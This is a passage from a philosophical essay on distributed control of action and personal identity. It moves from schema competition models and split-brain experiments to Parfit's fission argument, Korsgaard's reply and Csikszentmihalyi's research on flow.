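Norman and Shallice take an example of a slip from the psychologist James Reason. A man went to his garage to drive to work and found that he had stopped to put on his Wellington boots and gardening jacket. Suppose three schemas are active as he walks in, for putting on the boots, getting into the car and taking out the bicycle.

Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, turned the theory into a computer program, with activations between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.6. Their program combines several influences and adds random noise, but a simpler rule shows the principle. In each round, every schema gains half of its own activation and loses half of the combined activation of its two rivals. No activation can fall below zero. The boots are by the door, so their schema starts slightly ahead.

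| Schema | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Car | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Bicycle | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, the boots schema gains 0.275 and loses 0.325, which is half of its rivals' combined 0.65, and ends at 0.50. The bicycle schema drops out at once, which reduces the inhibition on the boots schema. In round 3 the boots schema passes the threshold and the man puts the boots on. The gap between boots and car has doubled in every round, from 0.05 to 0.40, without any part of the system comparing the three options.

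Suppose that the supervisory system adds 0.05 to the car schema and subtracts 0.05 from the boots schema at the start. The two schemas swap starting values, so the car's activation runs 0.55, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65 and the man drives to work. The adjustment left the car's starting value below the threshold, but mutual inhibition then enlarged its small lead enough for it to win.

If the boots had started more than 0.10 ahead, the same nudge would have failed, and the man would have put them on even while trying to keep the car in mind. Norman and Shallice predict failures like this when a stimulus triggers a habit strongly enough. They cite the Stroop effect, in which people trying to name the colour of a word's ink stumble because the word names another colour.

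Everyday slips fit the theory fairly well. Cooper and Shallice report that in Reason's research, people who had made a slip typically rated how distracted they had been as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. If their supervisory system was busy with something else, the stronger habit would have determined what they did, as in the boots example.

The theory also explains why people with damage to the front of the brain can seem both too rigid and too easily distracted. In a card-sorting test, they tend to go on sorting by the old rule after the experimenter has told them it is wrong. Without supervision, a schema that starts out much more active than the others is always selected, but when several are almost equally active, any small change in the person's surroundings can determine which one is selected. It counts in the theory's favour that it traces two apparently opposite symptoms to the loss of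 supervision.

There is less evidence that the supervisor is a separate system. When Cooper and Shallice damaged their program, it made errors like those of patients who struggle with everyday tasks. One such patient put oatmeal into his coffee mug nine times in 28 filmed breakfasts. But Myrna Schwartz and colleagues, who studied him, pointed out that weakened control within the routine system could also cause slips, without any second system. *Order and disorder in everyday action*, a survey of such theories, still leaves open whether there is more than one control system.

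Norman and Shallice's theory does not obviously dispense with a central executive. Zink, Lenartowicz and Markett (2021), in *A new era for executive function research*, count it among the models that have one. Norman and Shallice insist that their supervisory system only modulates what other processes do, and they are right that nothing is in charge of habits. In the garage example, though, the system had to favour the car over the bicycle, so the important choice came before the two competed. They accept that a willed act depends on an earlier decision to pursue some end. Their theory therefore supports the mechanism claim for routine actions and leaves it open for considered ones.

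### Agents, layers and drafts

Marvin Minsky, who had worked for Selfridge for a couple of summers in the 1950s, tried to explain considered decisions as well. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he divided the mind into agents, each too simple to think, and called a group of agents that accomplishes something together an agency. In one example, a child builds a tower of blocks through an agency called Builder. Builder switches on agents for beginning, adding a block and ending, and the agent for adding switches on others for finding, getting and putting. Builder by itself only switches other agents on, so building a tower takes the whole agency.

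Agencies often conflict. In Minsky's example, a child's agency for play includes both Builder, which builds towers, and Wrecker, which knocks them down. He proposed that the longer such a conflict lasts, the weaker the agency above becomes against its own rivals. If the child dithers too long between building and wrecking, playing gives way to eating or sleeping, and the deadlock ends without anyone judging between the two.

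Minsky explained self-control in the same way. Once, when he was getting sleepy over a problem, he imagined that a competitor, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and his anger kept him working. In his view, the agency for work couldn't switch off sleep directly, so it used anger to do it. Many small managers, each influencing a few agents, thus replace the executive. The theory is attractive, but Minsky seldom specified how strongly one agent should affect another, which makes it much harder to test than contention scheduling.

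The roboticist Rodney Brooks built working machines on a similar principle. In his subsumption architecture, published in 1986, several layers each connect a robot's sensors to its motors. The lowest layer of one early robot kept it from hitting things, the second made it wander in random directions, and the third made it head for distant places it had detected. A higher layer can replace the signals going into a lower layer or block those coming out, but the lower layer otherwise runs as before. If the top layer fails, the robot still wanders without hitting anything.

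Herbert, another robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from people's offices. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped turning, and its fingers closed whenever something broke a beam of light between them, so the hand needed no signal from another part of the robot that the arm had found a can. Fixed priorities and the state of the robot's surroundings determined what it did, without a central executive. Researchers have since compared the wiring of a fly to this arrangement. But Brooks had set the priorities in advance, and his robots could not reconsider them the way people do when they skip lunch to finish a job.

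In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), which is mainly about experience, Dennett argued against the idea that everything a person perceives comes together at one place in the brain, for an inner audience that then issues orders. He called this place the Cartesian Theatre. In his alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, many processes in different parts of the brain interpret the same events at the same time. Each interpretation can affect speech, memory or movement as soon as it forms, without first passing a central checkpoint.

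Dennett used a laboratory illusion to challenge the assumption that experience arrives somewhere in the brain at a definite moment. If a red spot flashes and then a green spot flashes a little to one side, people see a single spot that moves and turns green halfway across. The brain has no information about the green until the second flash. It may delay the whole experience until then, or people may experience two separate flashes and immediately misremember them. Dennett argued that no evidence, whether from introspection or outside observation, could decide between these accounts. He thought people feel they must choose only because they assume that experience has a definite time and place of arrival.

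Dennett's model deals with decisions mainly in its account of speech. He used Selfridge's demons to explain how people talk without composing every sentence beforehand. Many processes produce words at once, and some combination of words wins. Speakers may therefore find out exactly what they think by hearing themselves say it. The processes compete for influence without an executive, but Dennett gave no rule like the one in the garage example for working out which draft will win. His model is stronger as an argument against an inner audience than as an explanation of choice.

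### Colonies and governments

Dennett concluded that nothing in the head corresponds to the word "I", and he treated the self as a useful fiction, like a centre of gravity. In a story that Ismael quotes, he compares the search for a self to his search for trains on his first trip to London. He went down stairs marked "Subway", wandered along the corridors and came up on the other side of the street, because a subway in London is a pedestrian tunnel. Someone who follows the nerves in from the eye and out to the muscles will likewise find no self along the way.

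Ismael agrees that there is no such object, but she objects to the conclusion that people only organise themselves, as termites do. A self-governing system pools information from its parts, as when a ship's crew take measurements from different spots and combine them in the cabin to work out the ship's position. It also represents its own beliefs and aims, so it can notice when two of them conflict and revise one. People can therefore fault a supreme court for contradicting itself, but not its judges merely for disagreeing.

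Ismael's position is closer to Dennett's than it sounds. She notes that he accepts, in the details of his account, that people form a view on behalf of the whole that can influence what they do. She thinks his comparisons with colonies obscure this.

By her standard, the race between schemas in the garage, without the nudge, is only self-organising, and a person with nothing else would be rather like a termite colony. Each schema's activation depends on its own triggers and on its rivals. None of the activation values represents the fact that it is Tuesday, or that the man will lose his job if he is late again. Norman and Shallice concede that contention scheduling selects among schemas but cannot integrate information across them.

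Whether the nudge changes this depends on where it comes from. If it results from a process that combines the date, the state of the man's finances and his knowledge that he tends to drift towards the vegetable beds, then he is acting on a model of himself, and he governs himself when he drives to work. But a car advertisement on the radio could shift the activations by the same amount, and the race would run identically. His self-government lies in how the nudge came about, so it cannot be determined from the race alone. Ismael's objection therefore succeeds against the view that competition is enough to explain deliberation. It does not refute the mechanism claim, because she leaves open how the brain does the weighing.

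Some insects also come closer to self-government than the termite example suggests. When a honeybee swarm needs a new nest, scouts inspect several sites and dance longer for better ones. They also butt bees dancing for rival sites, which makes those bees stop sooner, and the swarm moves once enough scouts have gathered at one site. Thomas Seeley and other biologists have shown that swarms usually choose the best site available. The bees pool information for the good of the swarm, using mutual inhibition and a threshold much like those in the garage. As far as anyone knows, though, a swarm has no model of itself that it could check for mistakes, and having such a model seems to be the more important part of Ismael's distinction.

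### Pensioning off the executive

Baddeley planned to make his own central executive unnecessary by listing the abilities it would need and explaining them one by one, as Baddeley, Allen and Hitch describe. In 1996 he proposed four: focusing attention, dividing it, switching it, and linking working memory to long-term memory.

Logie describes an experiment on divided attention in which people repeated strings of digits while following a moving target with a stylus. The experimenters first found each person's limit on each task alone, then combined the tasks at those limits. Healthy adults, young and old, still managed 80 to 85 per cent of what they could do on each task separately, though their performance should have collapsed if both tasks drew on one central pool of attention. People with Alzheimer's disease did about 40 per cent worse than on the single tasks, even though the experimenters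 had adjusted these to suit them. Combining two tasks therefore looks like a specific ability that the disease damages, rather than part of a general reserve.

Baddeley thinks the evidence now counts against a single ability to switch between tasks. In 2000 he moved the central executive's storage into a separate component, the episodic buffer. By 2016 Logie thought that psychologists had explained enough of the central executive's work to drop the concept. He suggests that control arises from many interacting functions that use different but overlapping brain networks.

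Vandierendonck (2016), in *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control*, proposes three interacting components to replace the central executive. An executive memory maintains the current task, a collection of learned rules links situations to responses, and an engine carries out the strongest rule that matches the contents of working memory. Carrying out a rule either moves the body or changes those contents, so that a different rule may match next. In the garage, the contents to be matched would include the goal of driving to work. The engine could then carry out a rule for getting into the car rather than one for putting on the boots. If the man lost track of his goal, it might carry out the rule for the boots instead.

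Like the decision demon, the engine needs no understanding of the alternatives, because the strength of the rules and the contents of memory determine what it does. It resembles a central controller a little, in that every action passes through it. It is harder to explain how one goal rather than another gets into the executive memory. Vandierendonck allows for problem solving, in which a person who knows no route to a goal searches for one, but a man wondering whether to give up his job and become a gardener has to choose the goal itself.

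Zink and colleagues want to abandon the division between parts that control and parts that are controlled, and propose that any element can do both, as in a school of fish. They point out that damage to the prefrontal cortex, the usual candidate for an executive, does not always impair control, and that neither the site nor the size of the damage clearly predicts what will go wrong. This is good evidence against an executive in one fixed place. But their proposal also relies on a pool of highly connected hub regions, and if those hubs resolved conflicts between other regions, they would together be doing much of an executive's work.

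## 1968 onward: split brains, Parfit and whether a person is one self

If many regions of the brain share control of behaviour, cutting the connections between them ought to change how a person acts. Surgeons have cut the largest of these connections, the corpus callosum, in a small number of people with severe epilepsy to stop their seizures from spreading. It is a bundle of more than 200 million nerve fibres that joins the left and right hemispheres. Sperry (1977) recalls in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* that doctors tested such patients extensively in the early 1940s and found no consistent symptoms. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues found symptoms by giving information to one hemisphere at a time. By 1968 Sperry was asking what these "split-brain" patients implied for the unity of consciousness.

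### What each hand and the mouth reported

The experiments rely on how the brain is wired. Visual signals from the left of the point a person is looking at go to the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. Signals from the right go to the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. Normally the corpus callosum passes what each hemisphere receives to the other.

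In a typical trial, a patient stares at the middle of a screen while "key ring" appears for a tenth of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move, with "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient reports "ring" and shows no sign of having seen "key". But when the experimenter asks the patient to find the object by touch, the left hand feels through a set of hidden objects, rejects a ring and picks out a key. If "pencil" appears on the left and "toothbrush" on the right, and both hands search at once, the right hand may pick up the pencil and drop it while the left hand is still searching for it.

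Patients also give wrong explanations for what the left hand has done. *The Split Brain Revisited* (Gazzaniga, 1998) describes a patient who saw a snow scene on the left and a bird's foot on the right, and then chose related pictures by pointing to a shovel with the left hand and a chicken with the right. When Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux asked why the left hand had chosen the shovel, the patient answered at once that it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that controls speech had received no information about the snow. Gazzaniga calls the process that supplies such explanations the interpreter.

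Sperry heard other patients, puzzled by their own success, ask "Now, why did I do that?" while the left hand was solving a problem. Some shook their heads in disgust after giving a wrong spoken answer when only the right hemisphere had received the information needed to correct it. He concluded that the operation produces "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium".

Sperry's description of the trials makes this conclusion sound more obvious than it is. He writes that one hemisphere perceives a word and the other disclaims it, as if each were a person, but he observed a patient whose hand and mouth gave conflicting answers.

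The hemispheres can also appear to cooperate when they have not shared information. When one hemisphere received "bow" and the other "arrow", a patient of Gazzaniga's drew a bow and arrow. Given "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraper, not a tall building. Gazzaniga concluded that the hemispheres had taken turns controlling the drawing hand, so the two words came together only on the paper. Each hemisphere could combine words by itself. When "fire" and "arm" both went to the right hemisphere, the left hand drew a rifle.

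LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, found stronger evidence of two minds in a boy called P.S. His right hemisphere had enough language to spell out answers in Scrabble letters with his left hand. Donald MacKay, a sceptic, had said that a split brain is not a split mind unless each half sets its own goals and values. So LeDoux and colleagues asked P.S. questions aloud with the key words missing, and showed those words only to his right hemisphere. When asked who he was, he spelled "Paul". When asked what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", though in speech he said he would be a draftsman.

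P.S. also rated words for how good or bad they seemed. On one day, when he was hard to manage, the ratings that depended on his right hemisphere were much more negative than the others. About a month later, when he was calm, he rated how much he liked various people and things, and the two sets of ratings agreed exactly on 12 of 16 words. LeDoux and colleagues warn that P.S. shows what can exist in a split brain, not what usually does. Gazzaniga later added that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language.

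These experiments are evidence against a central executive located in a single part of the left hemisphere. If such a part made all of a person's choices, the left hand could not have picked the shovel because of snow that this part had no information about. But the results are compatible with an executive in each hemisphere, or with one in the brain stem, which the surgeons leave intact. The psychologist Jeffrey Holtzman found that the harder one hemisphere works, the harder it is for the other to carry out a second task, so the hemispheres do share something.

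### Counting minds

The philosopher Thomas Nagel asked in 1971 how many minds such a patient has, and considered five answers:

1. One, which depends on the left hemisphere, while the right produces only unconscious responses.
2. One, which depends on the left hemisphere, together with some stray conscious experiences that belong to no mind.
3. Two, only one of which can talk.
4. One, which draws on both hemispheres and is oddly disjointed.
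5. One in ordinary life and two during experiments.

Nagel rejected all of these accounts of split-brain patients. When a hand follows instructions, searches and chooses correctly, its responses are too intelligent to be unconscious, and the experiences that guide it are too well organised to belong to nobody. If the patient had one disjointed mind that was aware of both "key" and "ring", it should be able to put them together. Two minds would explain the laboratory results, but outside the laboratory patients behave like anyone else. Nor could a second mind exist only during experiments, since nothing in the brain divides when an experimenter switches on a projector. Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits these patients, and suspected that the unity of an ordinary mind is also a matter of how well its parts work together. Speaks (2006) points out in *Persons, brain bisection,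 and the unity of consciousness* that this threatens any theory that explains what a person is in terms of having a single mind.

His case against two minds is the weakest part of the argument. Two minds that shared a body, a past and a brain stem would agree about most things and would seldom receive conflicting information outside a laboratory. Sperry found that emotions pass quickly from one hemisphere to the other even after the operation. The patients' ordinary behaviour is therefore roughly what we would expect whether they had one mind or two.

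Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the experimental evidence in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. Like earlier patients, they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. But they could report whether something had appeared anywhere in view, and could recognise its position, orientation and identity far more often than chance. They did equally well whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech, even on trials where they felt confident. Pinto and colleagues inferred that the operation divides perception without creating two perceivers. In *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), they described the patient as a single conscious agent with split perception.

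Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz replied that the hemispheres might be cueing each other. If a picture reaches only the right hemisphere, a slight movement of the eyes or face could signal to the left hemisphere where it was, or which of a few familiar items it showed. In an experiment MacKay published in 1982, such signals were explicit. He showed a patient a number on the left, the patient guessed aloud, and the left hand pointed up or down until the guess was right. One could describe this as two agents playing a game, or as one agent who knows the number but has trouble saying it.

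The newest patients look more like Sperry's. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three German patients with a complete cut. In one test they touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who had to show the place on the same hand or the matching place on the other. One woman, TJ, was right 26 times out of 26 on the same hand and 4 times out of 30 across hands. She insisted she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand, although the touch test had shown that she could feel there. When she failed to arrange coloured blocks with her right hand, she blamed her eyesight, but her left hand then completed five of six patterns.

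Bekir and colleagues conclude that none of these patients shows the unity that Pinto reported. Their case is strong for touch. For vision, they used only spoken answers, so they did not repeat Pinto's comparison between hands and speech, and they had to keep many tests very short. One patient, NR, correctly named three of five objects in his left hand. They count this as no better than guessing, but their calculation assumes that he was choosing from five names he knew. If he did not know what the five objects were, three correct answers would be unlikely by chance. All three patients were also less than three years past surgery, so they had had much less time than many earlier patients to learn to cue themselves.

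A fourth patient, BT, surprised them. His surgeon had left about one centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum, in a part anatomists associate mainly with vision, yet six years later he passed every test, including all ten touches across hands. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned patients from the same group. Activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in those who had kept some fibres, but this coordination broke down in those who had kept none. Sperry had noted in 1977 that a strand this size was enough for animals to combine visual information from the two hemispheres.

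BT's result favours Nagel's suspicion that unity depends on how well the parts of a brain communicate. The fibres explain why BT can match a touch across his hands and TJ cannot. Someone who believes in an indivisible self can still say that both have one, but that doesn't explain the difference between them.

The more radical *Hemispheric disparity theory* sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that each person has one mind produced by one integrated brain, that split hemispheres have two separate experiences, and that split-brain patients' experience is largely unified. It rejects the first and treats the unity of everyone's mind as only apparent. But the case for the third claim rests partly on what patients report, and in most of them only the left hemisphere can talk. A report of unity from one hemisphere is weak evidence of what the other experiences.

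The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter accepts that a split-brain patient contains two thinkers, each with its own experiences and intentions, but argues that the patient is still one person. She holds that being a person requires a kind of self-consciousness that involves telling oneself apart from other people and dealing with them as others. The two thinkers don't do this with each other; each takes the whole patient to be itself. P.S. fits this description well. His two career plans differed, but when he answered through his right hemisphere, he gave the name everyone called him by. Schechter's view also removes Nagel's difficulty over ordinary life, since other people deal with one person and only an experimenter has any reason to distinguish the two thinkers. Her view also implies that something less than a whole person can form an intention.

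### One person becomes two

Parfit, in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* (1987), credits the split-brain cases with drawing him into philosophy. He held that the patients have two streams of consciousness during the experiments, and asked what unites the experiences within each stream. Belonging to the same person cannot unite them, because then the two streams would also be united with each other. Some relation among the experiences must unite them instead. If such a relation can unite each of a patient's streams, it can also unite an ordinary person's only stream, so no enduring self is needed to explain that unity. Hume and the Buddhists had reached a similar view long before the split-brain cases.

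His best-known argument takes the division further. Suppose that I am one of identical triplets and that an accident has fatally damaged my body and my brothers' brains. Surgeons divide my brain and put one half in each brother's body. Suppose also that either half alone could support all of my memories and character, which is not true of most real brains. Two people wake up. Both seem to remember my life, and both intend to finish the book I was writing. Parfit reasons as follows:

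1. If only one half had survived the operation, I would have survived, because people can survive losing half of their brain.
2. Each of the two people is related to me exactly as that sole survivor would have been.
3. I cannot be both of them, since they are two different people, and nothing about either makes him a better candidate than the other.
4. So I am neither of them.
5. But my relation to each contains everything that would have mattered in the case with one survivor, and a second success cannot turn the first into a failure.
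6. So identity is not what matters in survival.

Parfit argues that two psychological relations, connectedness and continuity, are what matters. Connectedness consists of direct links, as when a man remembers what a boy did, carries out an intention he formed last week or still holds a belief. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when the number of links from one day to the next is at least half the number in nearly every actual person's life. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

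A person can be psychologically continuous with an earlier self without being strongly connected to it, as a rough calculation by years shows. Suppose a woman keeps 90 per cent of her psychological links from each year to the next, and that half is enough for strong connectedness. She has 53 per cent of them after six years and 48 per cent after seven, so she is no longer strongly connected to herself seven years ago. After forty years she has only about 1.5 per cent. She is still continuous with her earlier self, because in every year she is strongly connected to herself the year before.

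Both relations, unlike identity, can hold between one person and two successors. Parfit also thought they could have almost any cause. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* describes his example of a machine that records every cell in a traveller's body and builds a replica elsewhere. On Parfit's view, the body matters only because something physical has to support the memories and intentions.

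People find this hard to accept. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit (1999) argues that this is because most people assume, often without realising it, that "Would the resulting person be me?" must always have a definite answer. It would if people were separate souls, so a believer in souls can reject step 4 and say that I am one of the two, though nobody could ever find out which. Parfit replies that no evidence supports this further fact.

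Other critics do not appeal to souls. David Lewis proposed that two people existed before the operation, sharing a body and a mind, and that surgery separated them. His proposal preserves the importance of identity, but it makes the number of people in a room today depend on what surgeons do tomorrow. Mark Johnston objected that even if identity is not what matters in this bizarre case, it may still be what matters in every actual life. I think Johnston is right that people need not change how they care about next week. But Parfit can still ask what they care about in caring about next week, and their memories, plans and affections seem a better answer than identity alone.

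### One body to act with

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that Parfit is right about what people are. She then asks why anyone should think of themselves as one person even at a single moment, and answers that the reasons are practical. A person has to act and has only one body to act with, so when two of her desires conflict, she must decide which to act on. She must also regard the decision as her own rather than wait to see which desire is stronger. Many actions also take time. Someone starting a medical degree could not intend to become a doctor unless she treated the person who will sit the final examinations as herself.

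*Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999) distinguishes two standpoints. People take the theoretical standpoint to explain and predict what human beings do, and there they may find only connected processes. They take the practical standpoint to decide what to do, and there each must think of themselves as one agent. Since nobody can avoid deciding, Parfit's conclusions about what persons are do not settle how they should live.

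Korsgaard imagines hemispheres that disagree, and argues that they have to reach an agreement because the body would accomplish nothing if each sent its own orders to the limbs. The search for the pencil and the toothbrush comes close to this case and shows that the conflict she describes is real. It is less clear that the patient has to resolve it by deliberating as one agent. When the patient drew the bow and arrow, the hemispheres shared a hand by taking turns, and neither had to know what the other was doing.

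Taking turns would not have helped P.S. choose a career. He could hardly train as a draftsman and a racing driver on alternate days, so he needed a single decision. He could work towards one because he could read what his left hand had spelled and hear what he said aloud. But deciding together requires shared information, which the need to decide together does not by itself provide. Korsgaard's argument gives a patient like P.S. a good reason to become one agent, but it does not show that he already is one.

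Thompson, in *Body as unity of action*, similarly objects that Korsgaard's account is too intellectual because it makes reason responsible for unifying the agent. Split-brain patients walk across a room without first deliberating about how to coordinate their legs. In much of what people do, the body and well-practised habits coordinate their movements, and deliberation matters mainly when those fail.

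A change of plan raises a different problem. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit land and intends to give it to the peasants. He fears that he will grow conservative, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as somebody else. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

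Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel bound to the young man and not to the older one. Korsgaard's account suggests something is wrong with the young man's attitude. He treats his later opinions as something that will happen to him, although he will have to form them himself. This seems a fair criticism of him at twenty-five, but it is less useful to his wife twenty years later, when the older man, deliberating sincerely as one agent, wants his land back.

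In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) argues against Bratman, whose theory of intention has grown into an account of the whole agent, held together over time by policies about what to count as a reason. Millgram would not expect a single set of commitments to last a lifetime, because people specialise, often several times. If the jazz guitarist retrains as a nurse at forty, whether a phrase needs to build will no longer count as a reason for what she does at work. Millgram argues that if a person's policies largely constitute her, she has no good way to discover that they were entirely wrong and decide on others.

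Korsgaard's argument still works within each part of the guitarist's life. It also covers the change itself, since the guitarist has to cancel her concerts and pay for the course. But it does not require a single plan that runs from music college to retirement. Practical unity lasts about as long as the plans that need it, so it is more like Parfit's connectedness than Korsgaard's reply to him suggests.

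### The self as a character

If plans cannot unify a whole life, perhaps a story can. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), Dennett compares the self to a centre of gravity. A hoop's centre of gravity is a point in empty space, so nobody could find it by taking the hoop apart, yet it helps to predict when the hoop will tip over. Dennett says that a self is likewise the point around which a person's stories about their own life cohere. It is the main character in those stories, and no part of the brain is its author.

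Dennett compares the self to a fictional character. If a novelist never mentions whether the heroine has a brother, there is no fact about whether she has one. Dennett can therefore accept that there may be no fact about how many selves a split-brain patient has. The chicken shed explanation is an example of the storytelling he describes, because a process with no access to the real reason produced a fluent account. But experimenters had to cut off the information to get this result. In an undivided brain the real reason may often be available, and then the story can be true.

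Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, agrees with Dennett that there is no single thing called the self, but for a different reason. He thinks that "self" expresses a way of thinking about something, namely as the one doing the thinking. What a person thinks about in this way varies. When they wonder what they are like, it is their self-image, which Velleman compares to a photograph in an album with "This is me" written on the back. When they remember a childhood birthday, it is the child through whose eyes they picture the scene. When they consider whether they acted freely, it is whatever governed their behaviour. Velleman thinks philosophers go wrong when they look for one object that fits all of these cases.

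Velleman says that a man in an identity crisis may no longer know who he is, because his self-image has fallen apart, though nobody doubts that he is the same man. The young Russian socialist seems to confuse his self-image with himself. He is right that his self-image might not survive, but it doesn't follow that he would become a different person.

Velleman disagrees with Dennett about whether the character is fictional. Dennett had imagined a robot with no self inside it that produces a novel about its own adventures. Velleman replies that the story can also affect what happens next. A person who thinks of himself as shy may be shy partly for that reason, and one who says that he is going to the library has given himself a reason to go there. Such stories are partly true because people act them out. P.S. might well have become a draftsman because he kept saying that he would. So the narrator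 has some control over the life without directing everything in it, which looks more like supervision than central executive control.

### What distributed decisions add to Parfit's argument

None of Parfit's six steps is about how brains make decisions. If each half of my brain contained its own complete executive, both survivors would wake up with one, and the argument would be the same. Parfit therefore does not need the mechanism claim, though it could still help him in two ways.

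Distributed decision-making supports the third step. If neuroscientists found a central executive in the left hemisphere and nothing like it in the right, I could say that I am whichever survivor received it, because he got the part that had always made my choices. If no part directs the others, neither survivor has such a part, and it is much harder to pick one over the other. This support is conditional, because if my decisions depend on constant communication between the hemispheres, half a brain might not decide as I do at all. Parfit would then lose his assumption that either half could carry on my mental life. The differences between TJ's two hands show that this worry is serious.

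The mechanism claim also removes one reason to believe in a further self. Some people believe in one because they cannot see how else many processes could produce a single action. A working account of distributed control, such as the race between schemas in the garage, explains how they can. Vasubandhu's point about the quack's spells then applies, since we lose one of the main reasons to believe in a self if it adds nothing to the explanation of action.

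Losing a support is not the same as being refuted. The argument from mechanism to identity would have to go like this:

1. No central executive produces a person's decisions.
2. If a person had an enduring self over and above the connected processes, that self would be a central executive.
3. So a person has no such self.

The conclusion follows, but the second premise is false. An enduring self might have experiences while the brain makes the decisions. It might also be one influence among many, sometimes affecting a decision without directing it. Both ideas may be wrong, but evidence about how schemas or hemispheres compete does not show that they are. To rule them out, a defender of the identity claim needs a further argument, such as Parfit's about what unites a stream of experience.

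The inference fails in the other direction too. Hume's commonwealth has a government but is still nothing more than its members and the ties among them. A brain could likewise have a central executive made of cells whose connections slowly change over a lifetime. If neuroscientists discovered such an executive, the mechanism claim would be false, but the identity claim would be just as plausible as before.

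## 1975 onward: flow described and measured

The experience claim needs its own evidence, because evidence about schemas and hemispheres cannot show what it is like to act. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, a Hungarian psychologist who worked in Chicago, gathered much of this evidence by asking people about activities they loved. In the online essay *Flow*, Csikszentmihalyi (2004) traced his theory to 1944–45, when he was ten and found that playing chess made him forget the war for hours.

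In 1963, as a doctoral student, Csikszentmihalyi spent hundreds of hours watching artists work. According to Cooper (2021), in *The Man Who Found the Flow*, he was struck that the artists ignored hunger and tiredness while they painted, then put the finished canvas aside. Artists working for the picture, money or praise should have cared more about the result, so he concluded that painting was its own reward. He called such activities autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

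He and his graduate students then interviewed 30 rock climbers, 30 basketball players, 30 modern dancers, 55 chess players and 30 composers. Each group's interviewer was a student who knew the activity. His 1975 book, *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety*, covers chess, climbing, dancing to rock music and surgery, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. He called the experience flow because so many people had used that image.

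The interviewees were enthusiasts describing their best moments, so the interviews are weak evidence of how skilled action usually feels. But the experience claim is only about what can happen, so a few trustworthy cases would be enough to support it.

### Conditions and experiences

Three of the nine components on the standard list are conditions that make flow more likely. The challenge has to match the person's skill, because people get bored when a task is too easy and anxious when it is too hard. They also need a clear goal and immediate feedback. In his bestseller *Flow*, first published in 1990, Csikszentmihalyi (2008) gives the example of Dino, an 85-year-old man, blind from birth, who restores old chairs. Dino wants a seat that will last twenty years, and he can feel at once from the pull of the cane whether the tension is right. Csikszentmihalyi adds that games and sports are designed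 to meet these conditions, and that their rules also make control possible.

The other six components describe the experience itself. People in flow concentrate completely. Their action and awareness merge, so they stop noticing themselves as separate from what they are doing. They lose self-consciousness, yet they feel in control. Time seems to speed up or slow down, and they find the activity rewarding in itself. Cooper reports that nearly every account Csikszentmihalyi's team collected mentioned at least one of the components on Csikszentmihalyi's list, and often most of them. Someone can therefore count as in flow without losing awareness of themselves.

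Some components of flow have weaker support than others. In a small sample of musicians, *Inducing and disrupting flow during music performance* found no significant correlation between flow scores and how distorted time had seemed (r = −0.10).

Until about 2000, Csikszentmihalyi listed the conditions for flow together with the experience of it. An explanation of flow needs to keep them apart, because if a challenge matched to skill is part of what "flow" means, the finding that such challenges produce flow is partly true by definition.

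### Losing oneself and feeling in control

Two of the six experiences seem to conflict. *The relation between the sense of agency and the experience of flow* (Vuorre and Metcalfe, 2016) quotes two athletes who illustrate this. Roger Bannister said of the first four-minute mile that his legs met no resistance, "as if propelled by some unknown force". The tennis champion Björn Borg, at his best, felt that he could put the ball anywhere on the court, with any speed and spin. Bannister sounds carried along, while Borg sounds in complete control, but psychologists cite both as descriptions of flow. *Control, Self, and Consciousness* attributes the apparent paradox to the common belief that a feeling of control goes closely with self-consciousness.

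One explanation in Csikszentmihalyi's work is that people in flow stop worrying about losing control. A guitarist who dreads the next chord change is thinking about herself and how she might fail. When the dread goes, much of that thinking goes too. If this is right, feeling in control and thinking less about oneself fit together well, because both depend on the absence of the same worry.

He also explained why flow seems to strengthen the sense of self that people lose during it, in a passage reproduced in Shugyokai's *The Self Enjoyment Paradox* (2022). He argued that people need an "I" to explain events only when they do something unexpected, such as succeeding against the odds. After they have coped with a hard challenge, the "I" may return as a "me" that is "stronger and more competent". A climber can forget herself while climbing and then take credit for the climb afterward, as Cook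 Ding does after cutting up the ox.

This second explanation doesn't account for why people say they feel in control during flow as well as after it. They might be adding that feeling in memory. Nobody can report on their own flow without turning their attention to themselves, so the reports nearly always come afterwards. *Time Flies When You’re Having Flow* makes the similar criticism that researchers have had to rely on people's memories because they have no established behavioural measure of flow.

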